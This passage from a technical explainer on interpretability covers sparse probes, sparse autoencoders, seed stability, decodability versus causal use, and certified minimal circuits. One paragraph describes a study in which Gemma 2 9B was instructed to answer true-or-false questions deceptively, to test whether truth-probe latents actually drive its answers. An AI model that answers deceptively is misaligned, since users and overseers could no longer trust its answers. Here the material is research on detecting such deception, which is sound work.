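Koriche and colleagues proved their bound on relevance error for explanations of a model's output, but the proof doesn't depend on what the function computes or where it sits in the network. It therefore also applies to a neuron, provided that the inputs are binary. They could be words that are either present or deleted, or image patches that are either visible or masked. The theorem also assumes outputs between −1 and 1. If a neuron's activation a is always between 0 and U, the rescaled activation

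f = 2a/U − 1

meets this condition, so the bound holds unchanged for any anchored explanation of f.

The loan example also works for a neuron, with the same numbers. A neuron that computes ReLU(income + debt + history − 1) has an activation of 2 for an applicant who meets all three conditions and 0 for everyone else. Here U is 2, so f is +1 or −1, like the loan decision. The anchored explanation based on income and debt therefore has a relevance error of 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the neighbors that match the applicant on both conditions have an activation of 0 instead of 2. The bound is again 0.42.

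Rescaling multiplies both errors by the same factor, so the choice of U doesn't affect this comparison, though it does affect how many samples are needed to estimate the fidelity error. The guarantee that required 2.9 million samples had a margin of 0.1, which is a mean squared error of 0.1U² in the neuron's units. A neuron whose activation is U on 2% of neighbors and 0 on the rest has a variance of only 0.02U², so this margin would be useless.

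The bound doesn't cover Oikarinen and Weng's formulas. Two photographs can contain the same concepts and still activate a neuron differently, so the activation isn't a function of the concepts. Researchers also can't remove the concept "dog" from a photograph as easily as they can delete a word. Koriche and colleagues tested their method only on model outputs.

### Writing an activation vector as a sum of directions

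For sparse coding, let y be the activation vector for one input and let the columns of D be the directions in a dictionary. The task is to

minimize ½‖y − Dh‖² subject to ‖h‖₀ ≤ k.

This is the same formula as for best-subset selection. The directions are the predictors, the coordinates of y are the observations, and h holds the coefficients, which researchers call the code. For example, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies a layer of GPT-2 Small with a dictionary of 16,896 directions. Each activation vector has 768 coordinates, so each regression has 768 observations and 16,896 predictors. Sparse autoencoders usually also require the coefficients to be nonnegative, and an exact solver can easily enforce this.

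There is normally no approximation error here. If the directions span the whole space, every vector equals some weighted sum of them, so all of the loss comes from the limit on how many directions the sum can use.

Certifying a code is nevertheless hard. There are far more predictors than observations, and autoencoders often use 30 or more directions per vector. Both conditions slowed L0BnB considerably in the tests described earlier. Each token also has its own activation vector and so needs its own regression. Even at one second each, a million vectors would take about 12 days.

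Other codes may also be nearly as good as a certified one. In any set of 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions, at least two have a correlation of 0.035 or more in absolute value. The overlap bound therefore can't guarantee that a code with more than 14 directions is unique, for any dictionary of this size.

### Why an encoder falls short

A sparse autoencoder avoids the search by using a fast encoder, which applies the same learned weights to every input and then a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU or a rule that keeps only the k largest values. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap. The gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code for every activation.

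The earlier example of greedy selection shows how a gap can arise. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be directions of unit length, with d₁ and d₂ perpendicular, and let the activation be d₁ + d₂. Suppose d₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with the activation. An encoder that scores each direction by its inner product with the activation gives d₁ and d₂ a score of 1 and d₃ a score of 1.27. Keeping the top two selects d₃ and one of the others, although d₁ and d₂ together reproduce the activation exactly.

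Training could find weights that handle this activation correctly. But O'Neill and colleagues prove that no single set of weights can handle all sparse codes when there are more directions than dimensions. In simplified form, for a ReLU encoder without added constants, the argument is:

1. Take an activation that consists of direction i alone, with a coefficient of 1. To recover it, the encoder must give latent i a value of 1 before the ReLU and every other latent a value of zero or less.
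2. Now add direction j, also with a coefficient of 1. The values before the ReLU are linear in the activation, so latent i now has a value of 1 plus whatever direction j contributes to it. The correct value is still 1, so direction j must contribute exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair. With N directions, the N × N table of contributions must have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is N.
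4. The activation has only M coordinates, so the table's rank can be at most M. Since M is smaller than N, this is a contradiction.

The theorem covers the worst case, in which an encoder must exactly recover every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work had shown a similar encoder can recover most codes drawn from a suitable distribution if its weights start close to the true dictionary. The argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or to methods that repeatedly refine a code.

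### Measuring the shortfall

O'Neill and colleagues then tested the encoder on synthetic data with 16 directions, 8 dimensions and 3 active directions per vector. They gave each method the true dictionary and measured how well its codes correlated with the true ones. An encoder with an extra hidden layer had a correlation nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's, and optimizing the code separately for each vector gave the highest correlation. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding's correlation was more than 10% higher than any other method's.

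The results on GPT-2 were less clear. The standard autoencoder used about 36 directions per vector and had a normalized squared error of 6.1%. The autoencoder with a hidden layer did better on both measures, with 31 directions and 5.5% error. The iterative sparse-coding method used about 19 directions but had 7.0% error, and O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't tuned it well. Each method learned its own dictionary, so these figures don't isolate the encoder's shortfall.

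*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by keeping the dictionary fixed. For one type of dictionary with few connections, the encoder and a version of orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, selected supports that overlapped by about 82%. The greedy method's relative error was 0.024 lower, which the paper attributes to refitting the coefficients by least squares. Recomputing the coefficients for the encoder's own support would therefore be a first step that needs little compute. For an ordinary dense dictionary, the greedy method was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

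*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder with a built-in greedy search, which picks a single direction, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the next to fit what remains. This makes it less likely to select redundant directions. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), proves that after each step the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, and that the reconstruction converges as the number of steps grows without limit. Neither guarantee shows that the first k directions are the best k. In the example above, this method would still start with d₃.

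Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the encoder's errors are largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy, which is probably the case in real networks. A code can also reconstruct an activation well while using the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that the encoder found the right support.

These comparisons all use greedy or approximate methods, so they give only a lower limit on the shortfall. An exact solver could also give an upper limit, even if it is stopped before it finishes. Suppose the encoder leaves 12% of a vector's squared length unexplained, the solver's best code leaves 10%, and the solver's lower bound on the unexplained share is 9%. The encoder's shortfall is then between 2 and 3 percentage points. A few hundred randomly chosen vectors would be enough to estimate the average shortfall.

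### Whether different training runs find the same dictionary

A certified code is minimal only for the dictionary given to the solver. In the extreme case, adding the activation itself to the dictionary reduces the code to one direction. More realistically, the code for a red square uses two directions if the dictionary has separate directions for "red" and "square", but only one if it has a direction for "red square".

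Autoencoders learn their dictionaries by minimizing a nonconvex loss, so the result can depend on the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two latents was at least 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their dictionary directions. For autoencoders with about 33,000 latents trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

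Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these weren't obviously noise. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its nearest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of words. The overlap between seeds was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

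Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 96 seeds to estimate how often each latent reappears. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. These are their results for one layer of GPT-2 and 16,384 latents:

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
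|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a lasso penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest values) | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The TopK autoencoder, like best-subset selection, strictly limits the number of nonzero coefficients, and its dictionaries were the least reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that this strict limit is the main cause. The lasso version was far more stable but explained less of the variance. With more training, the share of unstable latents in the TopK dictionary fell but leveled off at about 8%.

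The disagreement matters less than one might think from these percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, and that removing four times as many of them still hurt the reconstruction much less. The unstable latents from one run together covered nearly the same subspace as those from another, so the runs seem to find the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

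This can change the size of a certified code. Suppose one run learns the perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, while another learns (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2. An activation equal to d₁ needs one direction from the first dictionary and two from the second. An exact solver would correctly certify both answers. A claim that the activation lies in the plane of d₁ and d₂ would hold in both runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled directions from several runs and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionaries were more stable and explained about as much variance as before. It would make more sense to certify codes for such a dictionary than for one from a single run, but stability doesn't prove that the network uses these directions.

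### What a certificate would cover

No published study appears to have certified either kind of linear fit at scale. Concept regression is the more promising place to start, because current solvers have handled problems of similar size to one with 35,000 images, about 8,000 concepts and a budget of five. Related concepts such as "dog" and "mammal" would slow the solvers down. At one minute per neuron, a layer of 2,048 neurons would take about 34 hours. For sparse coding, certifying a sample of vectors with small budgets is more realistic than certifying every code an autoencoder produces.

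| | Concept regression: one neuron, many inputs | Sparse coding: one input, a whole activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| What exact search could certify | No other k concepts on the list fit these activations better | No other k directions in the dictionary reconstruct this vector better |
| What researchers estimate | The concept scores, unless people label every image; the error on new inputs | The dictionary, which they learn from data; the encoder's average shortfall |
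| What they assume | The list contains the right concepts, and their effects add up | The dictionary's directions are meaningful units, and another training run would find similar ones |

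## Whether the network uses the neurons selected

A neuron can predict a label well even if the network doesn't use it, and a small example shows that exact search can't detect this.

### A neuron that predicts but does nothing

Suppose two neurons in a layer receive the same weighted input t:

A = ReLU(t)
B = ReLU(t − 0.4)

Half of the texts are French, and t is 1 for these. For the other texts, t is 0 or 0.4, equally often. The network's output is 3A. Neuron B has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output.

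Neuron B is 0.6 for every French text and 0 for every other text, so it predicts the label perfectly. Neuron A is noisier and predicts the label with an R² of 0.89. With a budget of one neuron, an exact solver certifies B as the best choice. But setting B to zero never changes the output, while setting A to zero changes it from 3 to 0 for every French text.

Suppose the output is 5B instead, and A has no outgoing connections. The recorded activations and labels are unchanged, so the solver returns the same neuron with the same certificate. No method that uses only these data can distinguish the two networks. Adding the outputs to the data would distinguish them, unless B were an exact copy of A.

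The step from "this is the smallest accurate probe" to "this is how the network represents the label" therefore needs several premises, and different evidence tests each one:

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the information, and the probe has not just memorized the labels | Control tasks and new texts |
| No other set within the budget fits the dataset better | A certificate of optimality |
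| No other set fits nearly as well | A search for runners-up |
| Changing these neurons changes the output | Interventions on the neurons |
| The change is specific to the label | The same interventions on unrelated texts, and random changes of the same size |
| No other neurons do the same job | Interventions on larger sets of neurons |

Neuron B meets the first three conditions and fails the fourth. Exact search has no bearing on the last three.

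### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether probes memorize in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 categories. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these categories only by memorizing each word's category. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

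A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% accurate on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real task.

This supports using small probes, since a formula with five coefficients has little capacity to memorize thousands of words. But searching through many sets of neurons adds capacity, as the overfitting examples showed, so a fair control for a sparse probe would repeat the whole search on the random labels.

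The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a check on whether a property is decodable, meaning a probe can recover it from the activations. Neuron B would pass this check.

### Decodable but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For one type of network, a probe could still identify the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

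That experiment shows that a network can encode a property it doesn't need. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's activations to test more directly whether the model uses them. For each property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. With nothing removed, it was right 94% of the time.

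| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
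| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Removing phrase boundaries had almost no effect, although a probe could detect them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal. Removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions destroys nearly everything, even when the directions are chosen at random, so the result for grammatical dependency is weak evidence that BERT uses it. The results also depend on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

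Antverg and Belinkov similarly found that the individual neurons that best support a probe's predictions are not always the ones the model uses most. They changed the activations of highly ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Ranking neurons by mean difference did not give the most accurate probes, but the model used the neurons it selected more than those selected by either of the rankings derived from probes.

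The mismatch can also go the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a network that counts objects in an image and represents each patch as a vector. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that patch's vector with one from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, where the probes were much less accurate, the same replacement could change the answer from one to two. A researcher who picks the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore pick one where the network no longer uses the information.

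### When the best fit has no effect

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) found that minimizing a probe's loss can itself produce directions the model doesn't use. They trained probes on all the coordinates of a layer in Llama-2-7B to predict the birth years of people born in the 20th century. To test a probe, they took the activations for two people and replaced the first person's component along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move toward the second person's.

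| Direction | Mean squared error in predicting the year (standardized) | Mean squared error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on the effect of swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The least-squares probe had the lowest loss on the dataset, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing. The reason is visible in the formula for the coefficients. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, the coefficient on each component is

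covariance with the target / (variance of the component + λ/n),

where λ is the ridge strength and n is the number of observations. Without a ridge penalty, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous coefficient from a tiny covariance. Ridge regression prevents this.

More data would show that some of these covariances are due to chance. On a held-out fifth of the birth-year data, the least-squares probe's error rose to 0.38. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer for which they could list every possible input of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. The least-squares probe's loss was about 42 times lower than the ridge probe's, yet its error after interventions was about 110 times higher. One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared coefficients, and a certificate that covered the whole distribution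 would not have prevented this.

This gives a third reason to use a ridge penalty, after faster certification and better prediction, but the penalty doesn't replace interventions. In the example with A and B, B varies less than A. If we add a penalty of more than about 0.026 times the squared coefficient to the mean squared error, the solver switches from B to A, which is right if the output is 3A but wrong if it is 5B.

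Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge strength by measuring the effects of interventions, which got worse again when the penalty was too strong. They tested only one large model and only numerical targets, while most probes predict categories.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder latents once by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to that latent. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

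Removing 16 of the shared latents changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. This comparison favors the shared latents, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their effect on the answer. When they chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared latents and 9% for the probe-only ones. When they selected 16 latents by how active each was as well as its alignment with the probe, removing them changed 18% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 most closely aligned with the probe.

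### Removing single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested some of the neurons their sparse probes had found. In the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, they set one French-selective neuron to zero for every token. The model's loss on French text rose by an average of 8%, while its loss on other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron, mainly for French.

In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss by 0.2%. That model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and the effect was 40 times smaller. This could mean that larger models spread the same work over more neurons, but two neurons are too few to establish a trend.

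Gurnee and colleagues also removed individual neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their gender, their occupation or whether they were alive. They then asked the model to classify people by these facts. Removing a neuron had very little effect.

They give two possible explanations. The network may have computed the fact earlier, so that the neuron only responds to it, like neuron B. Or other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose a later layer uses the larger of two neurons' activations, and both neurons are active for athletes. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both removes the information.

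Removing neurons one at a time can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to remove them in groups, which they could choose using the near-optimal supports from an exact solver. If removing a whole group of substitutes has no effect, it becomes more likely that the network doesn't use those neurons, although a substitute could still exist outside the group.

### The case for starting with a sparse probe

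Sparse probes are still useful despite these problems. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a probe with few neurons can't easily memorize patterns or build its own representation of a feature, so its success is better evidence that the network represents the feature explicitly. They also point out that intervention methods are often too slow or too coarse to locate individual neurons in large models.

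A short list makes interventions practical. A layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs, but five neurons have only 31 nonempty subsets, and a researcher can remove each subset in turn. If the list contained both A and B, two interventions would be enough to tell them apart.

However, intervening on the selected neurons can't reveal a neuron that the network uses but the probe missed. In the counting network, information affected the output even where a linear probe barely detected it.

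### Certifying minimality under intervention

A certificate of causal minimality would need a different objective. For a set of neurons S, let f_S(x) be the network's output when the neurons in S work normally and all the others are fixed at reference values, such as zero or their averages. The problem is then to

minimize the size of S
subject to |f_S(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every input x of interest.

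In the first example, the output is 3A, so keeping only A reproduces it exactly, while keeping only B gives zero for every text. The smallest set is therefore {A}, even though B is the best predictor.

This problem is harder than regression because the constraint depends on the network's nonlinear response to each set, so the convex relaxations used for squared loss don't apply. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) solves the problem for small image classifiers by looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's behavior when all components outside the circuit are fixed.

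They distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network with two binary inputs and six components. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x₂.

| Type of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
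| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No other circuit is smaller | {v₁} |

Removing components one at a time until no single one can be removed gives only local minimality. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, each component seems essential when removed alone, but v₂ and v₃ cancel, so they can be removed together. Only cardinal minimality corresponds to the smallest size that an exact regression solver certifies.

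Hadad and colleagues get stronger guarantees when the test for a valid circuit is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. One pass of removing components then gives a subset-minimal circuit. Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on the size of every valid circuit:

1. Remove a small group of components from the full network. If the rest no longer reproduces the behavior, no part of the rest can do so either. Every valid circuit must therefore contain at least one component from that group, which is called a blocking set.
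2. Collect all the blocking sets up to a certain size.
3. Find the smallest set that contains at least one component from each of them. No valid circuit can be smaller than this.
4. If this set reproduces the behavior, it is provably a smallest circuit. If not, look for larger blocking sets and repeat.

In the example with two interchangeable neurons for athletes, neither neuron alone is a blocking set, but the pair is. Removing one neuron at a time, as Gurnee and colleagues did, can find only blocking sets of size one.

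Hadad and colleagues ran their tests on standard networks for recognizing handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, and for estimating an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. A verification program checked that the circuit's output scores stayed within a set tolerance for every input in a small region around the chosen images. For the strongest guarantees, the fixed components could also take any values they would have for inputs in such a region.

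The search covered blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit found was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. In other runs, the circuit was larger than the bound, so a smaller one might exist.

Verification was slow even at this scale. With the other components fixed at zero, finding a verified circuit for digits took about 10 minutes on average, compared with 0.3 seconds when the researchers checked only sampled inputs. The verified circuits averaged 16 neurons. The circuits checked only on samples averaged 13, but only 19% of them stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. For everyday objects, finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes. Current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

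The proof also depends on the regions, the tolerance, the components and the reference values that the researchers choose. Monotonicity holds only if the fixed components can take any combination of their possible values, including combinations that no single input would produce. There may also be more than one smallest circuit, as with the small XOR networks.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) proves a different property, stability. It uses results from many randomly altered versions of the dataset to guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that a limited number of edits to the dataset would not change the choice of components.

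For larger models, a researcher could search exhaustively within a shortlist. A shortlist of twenty neurons has 21,700 subsets of at most five. For each subset, the researcher could remove the other neurons on the shortlist, leave the rest of the network alone, and measure the loss on 1,000 texts. This takes 21.7 million runs of the network and no verification program. If any of these subsets keeps the loss within a chosen limit, the smallest that does is provably the smallest possible for that shortlist, those texts and that kind of removal. If the loss stays within the limit with all twenty neurons removed, the network either doesn't use them for the task or has substitutes elsewhere.
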